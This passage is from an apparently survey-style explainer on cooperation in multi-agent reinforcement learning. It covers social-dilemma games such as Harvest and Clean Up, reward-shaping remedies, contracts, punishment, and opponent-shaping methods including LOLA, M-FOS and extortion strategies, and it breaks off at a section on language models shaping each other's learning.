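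In *Wolfpack*, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a set radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Increasing the radius or the bonus for capturing together led to more joint captures. Some pairs met first and then hunted together, while in others the wolf that found the prey waited for its partner. Depending on the settings, the payoffs matched the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt or chicken.

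Agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering but less in Wolfpack, even though both games can produce a prisoner's dilemma and the payoffs alone would suggest the same behaviour in each. Leibo and colleagues explain this by how hard each behaviour is to learn. Defecting is the harder behaviour in Gathering, where it means aiming a beam at a moving rival instead of just picking apples, while cooperating is harder in Wolfpack because agents have to hunt together.

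In Gathering and Wolfpack, agents that gave more weight to future rewards (a higher discount factor) defected more, although such patience supports cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Gathering, this is probably because shooting a rival brings a reward only later, when the agent collects apples while the rival is away.

### Harvest and Clean Up

*A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017) studies a resource that agents can destroy. In its game, now usually called *Harvest*, apples grow back faster when more apples remain nearby. An apple regrows in about ten steps on average if more than four others remain within two squares, but takes about 100 steps if only one or two do. If none remain, the spot stays bare until the 1,000-step episode ends.

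A single agent learned to harvest apples sustainably. With a group of independent learners, the stock stayed healthy for about the first 900 episodes, while the agents were still learning to find apples. They then became so efficient that they stripped the map about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when they moved at random.

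The harvest recovered from about episode 1,500, mainly because agents had started firing a beam at rivals that removed them for 25 steps. With part of the group always removed, the apples had time to grow back. The total harvest ended slightly above its original level, while the attacks kept increasing. When the experimenters disabled the beam, the final policies were much less sustainable.

Perolat and colleagues measured equality, sustainability (how late in the episode agents collect their apples, on average) and peace (how much time agents spend in play), because returns alone would not show how the group had recovered. When only one agent in twelve had the beam, it drove the others out of a small territory and harvested there sustainably, while the others depleted most of the map. Rewards were more unequal on maps with walled regions that had a single entrance, where agents could easily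 keep others out.

Harvest is a *commons dilemma*, in which cooperation means taking less of a shared resource. Hughes and colleagues added a *public-goods dilemma*, where agents cooperate by doing work that earns them no reward. In their game *Clean Up*, five agents eat apples from an orchard, but waste builds up in a separate body of water and slows the apples' growth. Each episode starts with slightly too much waste for any apple to grow, so someone has to clean before anyone can eat. Cleaning earns no reward and keeps an agent away from the orchard. Researchers later included both games in Melting Pot, a set of tests with unfamiliar co-players.

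Independent learners did badly in both games, and Hughes and colleagues give two reasons. First, individual and group incentives conflict, because an agent that holds back gives up reward alone while the whole group shares the benefit. Second, the consequences are hard to learn. An agent has to connect the apple it takes now with bare ground hundreds of steps later, and most of what happens in between has other causes.

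### How the remedies change the payoffs

Most remedies change the rewards that agents learn from. The table shows how several of them affect one player's payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma.

| Change | Both cooperate | Lone cooperator | Lone defector | Both defect | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Defect |
| Guilt: lose half of any lead | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 1 | Match the other player |
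| Each receives the players' total | 6 | 5 | 5 | 2 | Cooperate |
| Exchange of tokens worth 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Unequal payoffs swapped | 3 | 5 | 0 | 1 | Cooperate |
| Each fines a defector 3, at a cost of 1 | 3 | −1 | 2 | −3 | Cooperate |
| Contract: a defector pays the other 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | Cooperate |

### Inequity aversion

Hughes and colleagues borrowed a model from behavioural economics in which people dislike unequal rewards. With N agents, agent i's utility is its reward minus two penalties:

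Uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0)

Both sums run over the other agents j. The first penalty works like envy and the second like guilt. In the prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector earns 5 more than its partner, so guilt reduces its payoff to 5 − 5β. Once β exceeds 0.4, cooperating with a cooperator is better than exploiting it. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium because it involves no inequality, so the game now resembles a stag hunt. Envy lowers the lone cooperator's payoff further, so it can help only if the agent can punish whoever is ahead.

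In the video games, rewards arrive at different times, so agents compare running totals in which older rewards count for less over time. They can also fine one another with a beam. Guilt increased cleaning and total reward in Clean Up, while envy did not. In Harvest, envy helped more, even when only one of the five agents had it, because that agent punished those who took too much. Guilt helped only slightly there when all five agents had it. Both penalties also help with delayed consequences, because agents feel the penalties as soon as one agent pulls ahead, long before the orchard is bare.

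The results do not hold in every version of these games. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, Kim and Sycara (2025) tested a four-agent version of Clean Up in which two agents always started near the orchard and two near the waste. Neither inequity-averse nor purely selfish agents learned effectively.

Rewards can also be unequal when no one has defected. In *Fairness over Equality*, Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026) give the example of two prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction and serves five extra years whatever happens. If both cooperate, the prisoner with the conviction serves six years and the other serves one. If the prisoner with the conviction defects alone, that prisoner serves five years and the other serves three. The defector still serves longer than the prisoner they exploited, but the gap has shrunk from five years to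 two, so envy adds a reason to defect.

Demir and colleagues saw this problem in a Harvest game where five agents earned 0.5 per apple and five earned 1.5. Inequity aversion penalised the low earners so heavily that they stopped moving. The proposed correction rescales each agent's recent reward relative to its own lowest and highest so far before comparing agents. Agents also estimate others' rewards from what nearby agents tell them, so no agent needs to see everyone's rewards. With these changes, both groups harvested actively and shot at each other less.

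The correction also worked in *Coins*, a game where two agents earn rewards for collecting any coin, but each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. When one agent earned three times as much per coin as the other, independent learners took every coin and averaged a return of zero, while the corrected agents learned to collect only their own colour. Designers can also give stronger social preferences to agents with more influence, but they must set the strength of those preferences by hand.

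### Shared and prosocial rewards

A designer can also reward an agent for its partners' success. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, found that doing this for a single agent made good outcomes more likely in games like the stag hunt and could increase that agent's own return.

One prosocial agent can help when the obstacle to cooperation is fear, but when the obstacle is greed, its partner can exploit it. In the stag hunt table, if Row maximises the players' total reward, it prefers stag once Column hunts stag with probability above three eighths, instead of three quarters. If both follow the gradient and Column stays selfish, about 45 per cent of starting points lead to stag, compared with one eighth when both are selfish. In the prisoner's dilemma, the same change makes Row cooperate whatever Column does, so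 a selfish Column defects, taking 5 and leaving Row with 0.

If every agent receives the group's reward, the dilemma disappears, but the lazy agent problem seen in team games returns. The benefits can also be shared very unevenly. When Kim and Sycara trained all four Clean Up agents on the group's average reward, one agent learned to spend most of its time cleaning while another took most of the apples. The Gini coefficient of the agents' individual rewards was 0.56, where 0 means equal rewards and 0.75 is the maximum for four agents.

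The proposed alternative has each agent estimate two gradients, one for its own return and one for the group's. When the two conflict, the agent follows the gradient of whichever return is currently lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other return. In Clean Up, this gave a similar average reward and a Gini coefficient of 0.22. Agents still have to share their rewards during training, and the proof that their returns become equal assumes that the two gradients keep conflicting.

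Designers can learn the shared part of the reward from data. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano, 2026) ranked 500 episodes of random play in a small Harvest-like game by how well the group coped with a sudden loss of apples. It then fitted a reward function that gives higher-ranked episodes higher scores, and trained agents on this reward combined with their own consumption.

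In a larger version with four agents, these agents ate the last remaining apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 of 50 for agents trained only on their own consumption. They also collected about 37 per cent more apples. The method needs a view of the whole environment, and its best version used features the researchers chose by hand.

### Gifts and learned incentives

Agents can also be given an extra action, called *gifting*, that transfers some of their reward to another agent. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, point out that gifting cannot change a game's Nash equilibria. A gift reduces the giver's reward and does not oblige the receiver to do anything in return, so a selfish agent playing a single round has no reason to make one.

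Other methods make the reward that agents give each other depend on behaviour. In LIO, each agent learns how much reward to give others for their actions. In MATE, agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x, which reward mutual cooperation and move reward from a lone defector to its victim. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) shows that MATE works in the prisoner's dilemma only if x is at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3. With the payoffs used here, x must be at least 1. If all the rewards double, the players face the same dilemma, but x must be at least 2.

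Altmann and colleagues relax the assumption that rewards stay the same. In their method, *DRIVE*, an agent that is doing at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own average reward and sends back the difference. The first agent then adds the difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own. In the prisoner's dilemma, if a defector gets 5 and a cooperator gets 0, the difference is −5 and the adjustment swaps their payoffs. This makes cooperation the better choice at any scale of rewards.

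With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE reached similar levels of cooperation in Coins and in a Harvest game with 12 agents. Altmann and colleagues then gradually raised the rewards, shrank them, increased them in steps or made them rise and fall. DRIVE kept its level of cooperation, apart from brief dips when the rewards came close to zero. MATE's cooperation fell in nearly every case, sometimes below that of plain independent learning.

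The guarantee assumes that all agents' rewards change in the same way and that agents report them truthfully. A false reply can impose an undeserved penalty. The swap also changes only the rewards used for training, so an owner who trained an agent on its real rewards could still profit from defection.

### Punishment

Punishment can remove the gain from defecting, but it creates a second dilemma because punishing lowers the punisher's own payoff while everyone shares the benefit. In the row of the table with fines, a player who leaves the fining to others gets a payoff 1 higher. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, found that giving standard independent learners a "punish" action is often not enough to make them cooperate.

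In one method, each agent first trains a network to predict which of a co-player's actions would harm it most. During play, it penalises a co-player for actions the network predicts will harm it, with larger penalties for more harmful actions. If the penalties fail to reduce defection, the agent punishes less often and so loses less of its own reward.

A public-goods game shows how large the fine must be. Five agents each hold 1 point and can put it in a pool, which the game triples and divides equally. A contributor gets back 0.6 of its own point, so it loses 0.4 by contributing. If the four others each fine a non-contributor δ, contributing is worthwhile once δ exceeds 0.1, because the total fine is then larger than 0.4. In simulations, cooperation was complete when δ was at least 0.3. At 0.2, it was complete only if the punisher lost no more than 0.4 by punishing.

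Tang and colleagues also tested which parts of the method mattered in four games that each last many steps. The table shows the group's total reward, not counting fines or the reward agents give up to punish others.

| Game | Full method | Always punishes detected defection | Untrained detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins | 24.6 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| Clearing snow that blocks everyone | 119.6 | 119.5 | 31.8 |
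| Stag hunt | 19.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 |
| Foraging with forbidden berries | 439.3 | 438.8 | 60.6 |

Recognising defection accounted for nearly all of the method's effect. Adjusting how often to punish added almost nothing when all agents used the method, because they soon stopped defecting, but it did reduce pointless punishment of opponents that never changed their behaviour. The method avoids the second dilemma without solving it, because a fixed rule decides when to punish and agents therefore cannot learn to leave punishment to others.

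### Partner choice, reputation and reciprocity

Agents may not need fines if they can refuse to deal with defectors. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work by Nicolas Anastassacos and colleagues in which agents saw one another's recent actions and chose their partners. The agents learned to seek out cooperators and to avoid or retaliate against defectors, a strategy similar to tit-for-tat.

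Reputation extends this to strangers, if enough of them hear about past defections. Suppose a defector earns 5 from every partner who has not heard about its defections and nothing from those who have, because they refuse to play. A cooperator earns 3 each round. If each new partner has heard with probability h, steady cooperation is at least as good as steady defection once γh reaches 0.4, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, about 44 per cent of partners must have heard. However, Son and colleagues' experiment with partner choice showed that more information is not always better for learning agents.

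Agents that cannot choose their partners can still reciprocate. Morri and colleagues' method lets them do so without sharing or altering rewards. The agent learns to predict how its co-player will respond to each of its actions, then estimates the co-player's return by applying its own Q-function with the roles reversed. It derives a cooperative policy by adding this estimate to its own value, and a hostile policy by subtracting it. The agent starts with the cooperative policy, switches to the hostile one for a fixed period when the co-player's actions have harmed it too much, and then returns to cooperation.

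Morri and colleagues paired this agent with a selfish learner that used PPO while both were still training. One of the games was the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a number from 2 to 10. Both receive the lower number, but whoever named it gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less, so each has a reason to undercut the other.

| Game | Best possible total | PPO with its own copy | PPO with the reciprocal agent |
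|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma (4 for a lone defector) | 6 | 2 | 5.99 |
| Stag hunt | 8 | 4 | 7.98 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 20 | 14 | 16.8 |

The threat of retaliation was essential in the prisoner's dilemma. When the agent always used its cooperative policy, it averaged 0.7 and the PPO learner 3.7. In a small two-player version of Clean Up, however, where the difficulty was mostly in dividing the work, the total rose only from 14 to 16 with the switching agent and to 18 with the unconditional cooperator, and runs varied enough for these results to overlap.

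The method resembles opponent shaping but does not model how the co-player learns. It has been designed only for two players who can see the whole state. In a larger group, an agent that stops cooperating may hurt everyone, including those who did nothing wrong.

### Contracts and their enforcement

Christoffersen and colleagues let agents agree in advance on payments that depend on what happens. One agent proposes a contract, and it takes effect only if all the others accept. Agents can still act as they like, but the contract changes their rewards. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma any defector must pay f to the other player:

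| With the contract | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | f, 5 − f |
| **Row defects** | 5 − f, f | 1, 1 |

If both defect, the payments cancel out. Against a defector, cooperation is better once f exceeds 1. Against a cooperator, it is better once 3 exceeds 5 − f, so f must exceed 2. When f is above 2, cooperation is therefore better whatever the other player does. When f is between 1 and 2, the contract removes fear but leaves greed, and the game becomes a form of chicken. Both players have a reason to sign a contract with f above 2, since each gets 3 with it and 1 without it.

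Contracts can also pay agents for work they would not promise to do for free. In Clean Up, a selfish agent would not commit to cleaning, but it may accept a payment for each square it cleans, and an agent that picks apples can gain by offering one. After the same amount of training in Clean Up and Harvest, agents trained with a procedure designed for contracts did about as well as a single controller running all the agents, or better.

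Christoffersen and colleagues also proved that, in Markov games where every agent sees the full state, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the agents' total return if they can choose from a rich enough set of contracts. However, the proposer keeps the whole gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, Row can add a signing fee of 2, which gives Row 5 and leaves Column with 1, the same as Column would get without a contract.

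In these experiments the simulator enforces the contracts by changing the rewards directly, so no agent can break one. Between agents with different owners, an enforcer has to observe what happened, work out who defected and collect the payment f. If it catches a defection with probability d, the expected payment is only df, so f must exceed 2/d. That means f must be more than 4 if the enforcer catches half of all defections, and more than 6 if it catches a third. A payment above 6 is more than a lone defector earns in the round, so the enforcer would have to hold a deposit from each player before the game begins.

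## Can agents steer one another's learning towards cooperation?

Contracts, fines and shared rewards change the payoffs that agents learn from. In *opponent shaping*, the payoffs stay the same, and an agent chooses actions for their effect on what a co-player will learn. It does this because a co-player that has learned to cooperate may be worth more than the immediate gain from exploiting it. By convention, "opponent" includes partners.

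### Looking one learning step ahead

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the idea with a method known as LOLA. A *naive learner*, this literature's name for an independent learner, adjusts its parameters θ¹ to raise V¹(θ¹, θ²), its expected return given the co-player's current parameters θ². A LOLA agent instead maximises the return it expects after the co-player's next learning step:

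V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²)

Here ∇₂ is the gradient with respect to the co-player's parameters and η is the size of the co-player's step. If the step is small, this value is roughly V¹ + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇₂V¹, which is the agent's present return plus what it gains or loses from the step. The agent can influence the step, because V² depends on θ¹ as well. Foerster and colleagues differentiate with respect to θ¹ while holding ∇₂V¹ constant, which gives the direction in which the agent should move:

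∇₁V¹ + η (∇₂V¹)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V²

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second, the shaping term, multiplies the agent's gain from a change in the co-player's policy by the cross-derivative of V², which measures how the agent's policy alters the direction of the co-player's learning.

We can work this out exactly for single-round games. As before, Row chooses the first action with probability p and Column chooses it with probability q.

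| Game | Row's ordinary gradient | Row's gain as q rises | Cross-derivative of Column's payoff | Shaping term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | −(1 + q) | 4 − p | −1 | −η(4 − p) |
| Stag hunt | 4q − 3 | 4p | 4 | 16ηp |
| Matching pennies | 4q − 2 | 4p − 2 | −4 | −8η(2p − 1) |

In the stag hunt, the extra term pushes Row towards stag, because Column has more reason to hunt stag when Row does. With η = 0.1, two hunters who start with the same probability of hunting stag both end up hunting it if that probability exceeds 54 per cent, compared with 75 per cent without the term. In matching pennies, the term pulls p back towards one half, a correction that independent learners lack. If all step sizes are 0.05, the squared distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 4 per cent with each step instead of growing by 4 per cent.

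In the prisoner's dilemma, shaping adds to the pressure on Row to defect. Column gains 1 + p by switching to defection, so its incentive to defect grows as Row cooperates more. Row should therefore cooperate less if it wants Column to learn cooperation.

### Why shaping needs memory

The sign can change once the game repeats and Row can respond to what Column did. Suppose that Row cooperates with probability a after Column has cooperated and with probability b after Column has defected. Column cooperates with probability q in every round, and both players care about their average payoff over a long game. The slope of Column's payoff in q is then

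4(a − b) − 1 − b − 2q(a − b)

Raising a by a small amount increases this slope by 4 − 2q times that amount, and raising b by a small amount decreases it by 5 − 2q times that amount. The cross-derivative therefore has two parts with opposite signs. A player without memory has to raise a and b together, so the two effects add up to −1, as in the single round. A player with memory can change them separately. The next table shows Row's first step when a, b and q all start at one half and η is 0.1.

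| Row's probability of cooperating | Ordinary gradient | Shaping term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After Column cooperated (a) | −0.75 | 1.05 | 0.30 |
| After Column defected (b) | −0.75 | −1.40 | −2.15 |

Row learns to cooperate when the other player has just cooperated and to defect otherwise, as tit-for-tat does. In this example, a rises only if η exceeds about 0.07. An agent that looks one step ahead has little reason to reciprocate with a co-player that learns slowly.

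### What LOLA agents learned

Foerster and colleagues gave each agent a policy of five probabilities, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. In their prisoner's dilemma, each agent received −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 0 and a lone cooperator −3. Across 50 training runs with exact gradients, LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81 per cent of the time and averaged −1.06 a round, while naive learners averaged −1.98. When the LOLA agents had to estimate gradients from sampled games, these figures fell to 66 per cent and −1.17. In repeated matching pennies, LOLA agents with exact gradients almost always settled on playing heads and tails with equal probability.

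In the game Coins, naive learners picked up coins of either colour, while about 80 per cent of the coins that LOLA agents took were of their own colour. That share fell to about 60 per cent when the agents had to estimate each other's parameters from behaviour instead of reading them directly.

The derivation assumes that the co-player is naive, so when two LOLA agents meet, each is wrong about the other. *COLA* (2022) describes the resulting behaviour as "arrogant", because each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in return. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can lead to very poor results in a game of chicken where each driver scores −100 in a crash. LOLA agents drive straight to make the other driver swerve, which works against most learners, but pairs of LOLA agents averaged −85.96.

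LOLA can also push agents away from stable outcomes that ordinary learning would preserve. According to *LOQA* (2024), one successor blends LOLA with a more stable look-ahead rule that has strong convergence guarantees. Another, COLA, drops the assumption that the co-player is naive to try to remove the inconsistency it creates.

### Extortion

A player who can steer a learner may steer it towards an unequal outcome. *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that one player can impose an unequal split with a fixed strategy that depends only on the previous round. A player's *surplus* is its average payoff minus the mutual-defection payoff of 1. In the paper's example, player X forces its surplus to be three times player Y's, whatever Y does.

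| Last round | X cooperates next with probability | Change from X's last move | X's surplus minus three times Y's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 11/13 | −2/13 | 2 − 6 = −4 |
| Only X cooperated | 1/2 | −1/2 | −1 − 12 = −13 |
| Only Y cooperated | 7/26 | 7/26 | 4 + 3 = 7 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third column, a cooperative last move counts as probability 1 and a defection as 0. The last column is 26 times the third in every row. Over a long game, the changes in the third column must average zero, because X's probability of cooperating cannot keep rising or falling forever. The last column must therefore average zero too, so X's surplus is three times Y's.

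Y's best reply is to cooperate in every round. X then averages about 3.73 and Y about 1.91, which is less than the 3 Y would get from mutual cooperation but more than the 1 it would get by defecting. If Y learns by following its own gradient, it will tend to move towards this outcome. The share X can demand is limited, because as the ratio grows, Y's best payoff falls towards 1 and its reason to cooperate disappears. With a ratio of 1, the same construction includes tit-for-tat.

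A co-player that understands it is being extorted can refuse to go along. If Y defects until X changes its strategy, Y loses a surplus of 0.91 and X loses one of 2.73. Press and Dyson compare this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other can accept it or leave both with nothing. Refusal works only if X is watching and willing to change. *Outlearning extortioners* argues that "unbending" strategies can foster fairness against an extortioner.

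People sometimes give in to extortion. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports laboratory experiments in which people played against computer programs. When the games were long and people knew that they faced a computer, extortionate programs outscored generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged a higher payoff than mutual cooperation would have given them.

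Two extortioners do badly against each other. If each forces its own surplus to be three times the other's, both surpluses must be zero, and each gets 1. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (2012) argues that extortioners able to recognise one another would have only a short-lived advantage, because other strategies would evolve to counter it.

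### Shaping over many updates

LOLA anticipates one step of a co-player's learning. M-FOS, a method from Lu and colleagues, treats the co-player's whole course of learning as a *meta-game*, in which each move is a complete policy for the next episode of the ordinary game. After each episode, the co-player updates its policy with its own learning rule, and the M-FOS agent uses both policies to choose its next one. It aims to maximise its total return over 100 such episodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning or evolutionary search can train the agent, so it needs no derivatives of the co-player's learning rule.

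The table uses the same payoffs as the LOLA experiments.

| Pairing in the prisoner's dilemma | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| LOLA with a naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS with a naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS with LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS with M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

The naive learner scored below −2, the minimum it could have got by always defecting. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner became cooperative, then alternated between an extortionate policy and plain defection. The learner's gradient steps were too small to keep up with these switches, so part of M-FOS's gain came from the learner's slowness. Against a co-player that could see each new policy in advance and reply almost optimally, M-FOS still averaged −0.71, with a strategy close to Press and Dyson's extortion.

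Foerster and colleagues had found, encouragingly, that a more elaborate version of LOLA could not exploit the original, but M-FOS could. Its success depended on how Lu and colleagues trained it. The version trained by evolutionary search produced the −0.73 in the table, while the version trained by reinforcement learning averaged −1.03 to LOLA's −1.02.

To cooperate with each other, two M-FOS agents needed a training schedule in which each trained first with naive learners and then, more and more often, with another M-FOS agent. Without the schedule, they are independent learners in the meta-game, and the outcome again depends heavily on where they start. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplified the M-FOS design to a single network whose memory carries over from one episode to the next.

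### Advantage alignment

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, reduce shaping to a change in how an agent scores its own actions. They assume that the co-player learns to maximise its own return and that it chooses actions with higher Q-values more often, according to a fixed formula. If A¹ₜ is the agent's advantage at time t, in the same sense as in MAPPO, and A²ₜ is the co-player's, the agent learns from

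A*ₜ = A¹ₜ + βγ (Σₖ﹤ₜ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A¹ₖ) A²ₜ

where β sets the strength of shaping. The sum in brackets is positive if the interaction has gone better than expected for the agent so far, and the agent then favours actions that benefit the co-player. If the interaction has gone badly, it favours actions that hurt the co-player.

Suppose βγ is 0.5 and cooperating now has an advantage of −0.5 for the agent and 1.5 for the co-player. After a good history, with a sum of 2, cooperation scores −0.5 + 0.5 × 2 × 1.5 = 1. After a bad history, with a sum of −2, it scores −2. The agent therefore reciprocates without being programmed to play tit-for-tat.

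Duque and colleagues proved that LOLA's shaping term has a similar form under certain technical conditions. Their agents learned something close to tit-for-tat in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In Coins, they cooperated with one another and avoided exploitation by an agent that always defects. The method also achieved the best results at the time in a version of Harvest, a much larger game than most shaping methods had handled. For groups, the formula adds up the shaping terms for all co-players. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applied this version to investment policy.

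Another proof shows that the shaping term is zero at any Nash equilibrium. The method therefore doesn't disturb a good equilibrium, but mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so the method has to steer agents elsewhere before they reach it.

### How mutual extortion can turn into cooperation

M-FOS and LOLA agents exploit naive learners but often cooperate with agents of the same type. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation. Its agents use one network that takes the history of play across many episodes as input, so they can detect changes in a co-player as it learns.

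Training such an agent raises a credit assignment problem. A naive learner usually updates its policy from a batch of B games played in parallel. An action by the shaping agent affects only one of these games, but through the learner's update it affects all B games in the next episode. Meulemans and colleagues derived a policy gradient that counts both effects correctly. It credits an action with 1/B of the return still to come in the current game, plus the average return over all B games in later episodes. M-FOS gives the current episode too much weight. When Meulemans and colleagues trained the same network with the M-FOS rule, the agents ended up defecting.

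They studied the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 2 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator. Three experiments support the explanation:

1. A learning-aware agent trained with naive learners learned to extort them, even if it began by always defecting.
2. When two of these extortioners then trained together, both became cooperative.
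3. Agents that trained in a mixed group, with naive learners as well as learning-aware agents, learned to cooperate with other learning-aware agents. In groups without naive learners, they remained stuck in mutual defection.

The second result depends on learning, because two extortioners with fixed strategies get no surplus from each other. Extortion works by making cooperation the victim's best reply, so when two players extort each other and both follow their gradients, each learns to cooperate more.

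The naive learners are needed because they preserve the incentive to reciprocate. An agent that watches them adapt can discover that its own behaviour changes theirs. In a group of only learning-aware agents, an agent doesn't see the others learn over the period it can observe, so its training contains no evidence that reciprocity would benefit it.

The same account explains when LOLA works. A LOLA agent simulates its co-player taking naive learning steps. After a few steps, the simulated co-player still resembles the real one, which is also trying to extort, but after many steps it has learned to give in. LOLA agents that looked only a few steps ahead cooperated, whereas those that looked many steps ahead scored poorly with each other. Meulemans and colleagues froze a policy that had looked 20 steps ahead and trained a new naive learner against it. The policy extorted the learner, which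 suggests that the low scores came from two agents trying to extort each other rather than from defection.

The results also held in a simplified two-player Clean Up game. Learning-aware agents got naive learners to do more of the cleaning and attack less. The naive learners still earned more than they did with agents trained by earlier methods, because the orchard produced more apples. When learning-aware agents played each other, they shared the cleaning more evenly.

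### Cooperation through in-context learning

All these methods need either a model of the co-player's learning or a division between agents that update quickly and agents that watch them. *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) removes both requirements by using *in-context learning*, in which a network adapts to what it observes within an episode without changing its weights. Such an agent can act as the naive learner within an episode, while ordinary training between episodes turns it into a shaper.

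Each game was a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, with the same payoffs that Meulemans and colleagues used. The learning agents played half their games with another learning agent and half with a fixed strategy defined by five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each outcome of the previous round. Each probability was drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Nobody told the agents which kind of co-player they had.

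Weis and colleagues tried two training methods. One was advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard form of independent learning. The other, *predictive policy improvement*, trains a network to predict the agent's own actions as well as its observations and rewards. The network first learns from 200,000 games between random fixed strategies. The agent then uses it to simulate the next 15 rounds and favours actions that lead to higher simulated returns. The network trains on the resulting games, and the cycle repeats 30 times.

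With both methods, and across 10 random seeds, the agents learned to cooperate with each other. Two changes to the training prevented this:

| Training | Result between learning agents |
|---|---|
| Half with random fixed strategies, co-player unidentified | Cooperation |
| The same mixture, but each agent learns at the start whom it faces | Defection |
| Learning agents only | Defection |

Agents become open to influence when training gives them a general habit of adapting within a game. Training does not produce this habit if an agent already knows whom it faces, because it does not need to infer this from the co-player's behaviour, or if it only ever meets another learner, because it then has no variety to adapt to. For predictive policy improvement, the second change also replaced the games used in the initial training with random moves, so that comparison does not isolate the effect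 of the co-players.

Further experiments separated the mechanism into three steps. In the first, an agent trained only with random fixed strategies learned to identify a new strategy during play and move towards the best reply. Weis and colleagues then froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned extortion, exploiting the first agent's adaptation to push it into unequal cooperation. Finally, they trained two of these extorting agents together. Each got the other to cooperate more within a game, and training reinforced the change across games.

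The last step was less reliable with A2C. Pairs of A2C extortioners also moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back to defection, depending on the seed. The A2C extortioner had earned more from its frozen victim than its counterpart had, about 1.25 a round compared with 0.9, apparently through a complicated strategy fitted to that victim.

In common-interest games, varied training partners help an agent cope with unfamiliar conventions, but here they leave each agent exploitable enough for the other to influence. The resulting cooperation is conditional. Partway through training, the agents defected heavily once they recognised a fixed strategy that did not reciprocate. Weis and colleagues suggest that language models, which already learn in context and train on varied behaviour, might come to cooperate in the same way. They tested only small networks, and only on the prisoner's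 dilemma.

### What a shaping agent must know

Methods that work in simulation often use information that a real co-player would keep private. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares what each method requires.

| Method | Information about the co-player |
|---|---|
| LOLA | Its parameters, payoffs and learning rule |
| Advantage alignment | Estimates of the values of its actions |
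| M-FOS | Its policy in matrix games, its rewards in Coins |
| Learning-aware policy gradients | Its observed behaviour |
| DUOS (Lee and colleagues' method) | Its observed behaviour |

DUOS learns an update rule that trains the agent's policy. After each match, a network takes as input how often each outcome occurred, how the co-player responded and the agent's reward, then adjusts the agent's probability of cooperating after each outcome. The network trains over many "lifetimes" of 100 matches, 40 per cent of them with a copy of itself, 40 per cent with naive learners and the rest with co-players that almost always cooperate or almost always defect. In tournaments covering four matrix games and Coins, DUOS had the highest average score of any method, and also the highest when each method played with copies of itself.

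For the second result, Lee and colleagues credit both agents with the pair's average payoff during training with copies. This directly rewards mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, so the cooperation between copies did not come from self-interest alone.

*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) targets a co-player's beliefs instead of its parameters. The agent works out how its actions will change what others believe about it, and its reward determines whether it informs or misleads them. The method improved behaviour in controlled mixed-motive games. In richer games with hidden roles, the results were sensitive to the quality of the value estimates and the scale of the gradients.

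### Language models as shapers and targets

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) tested whether one language model could shape another's learning by playing with it. Both agents were copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model. They played five episodes of 20 rounds each, choosing each action by writing a single token. The target updated its weights after every episode to raise its own return. The shaper saw a running count of past outcomes and updated its weights only after all five episodes.

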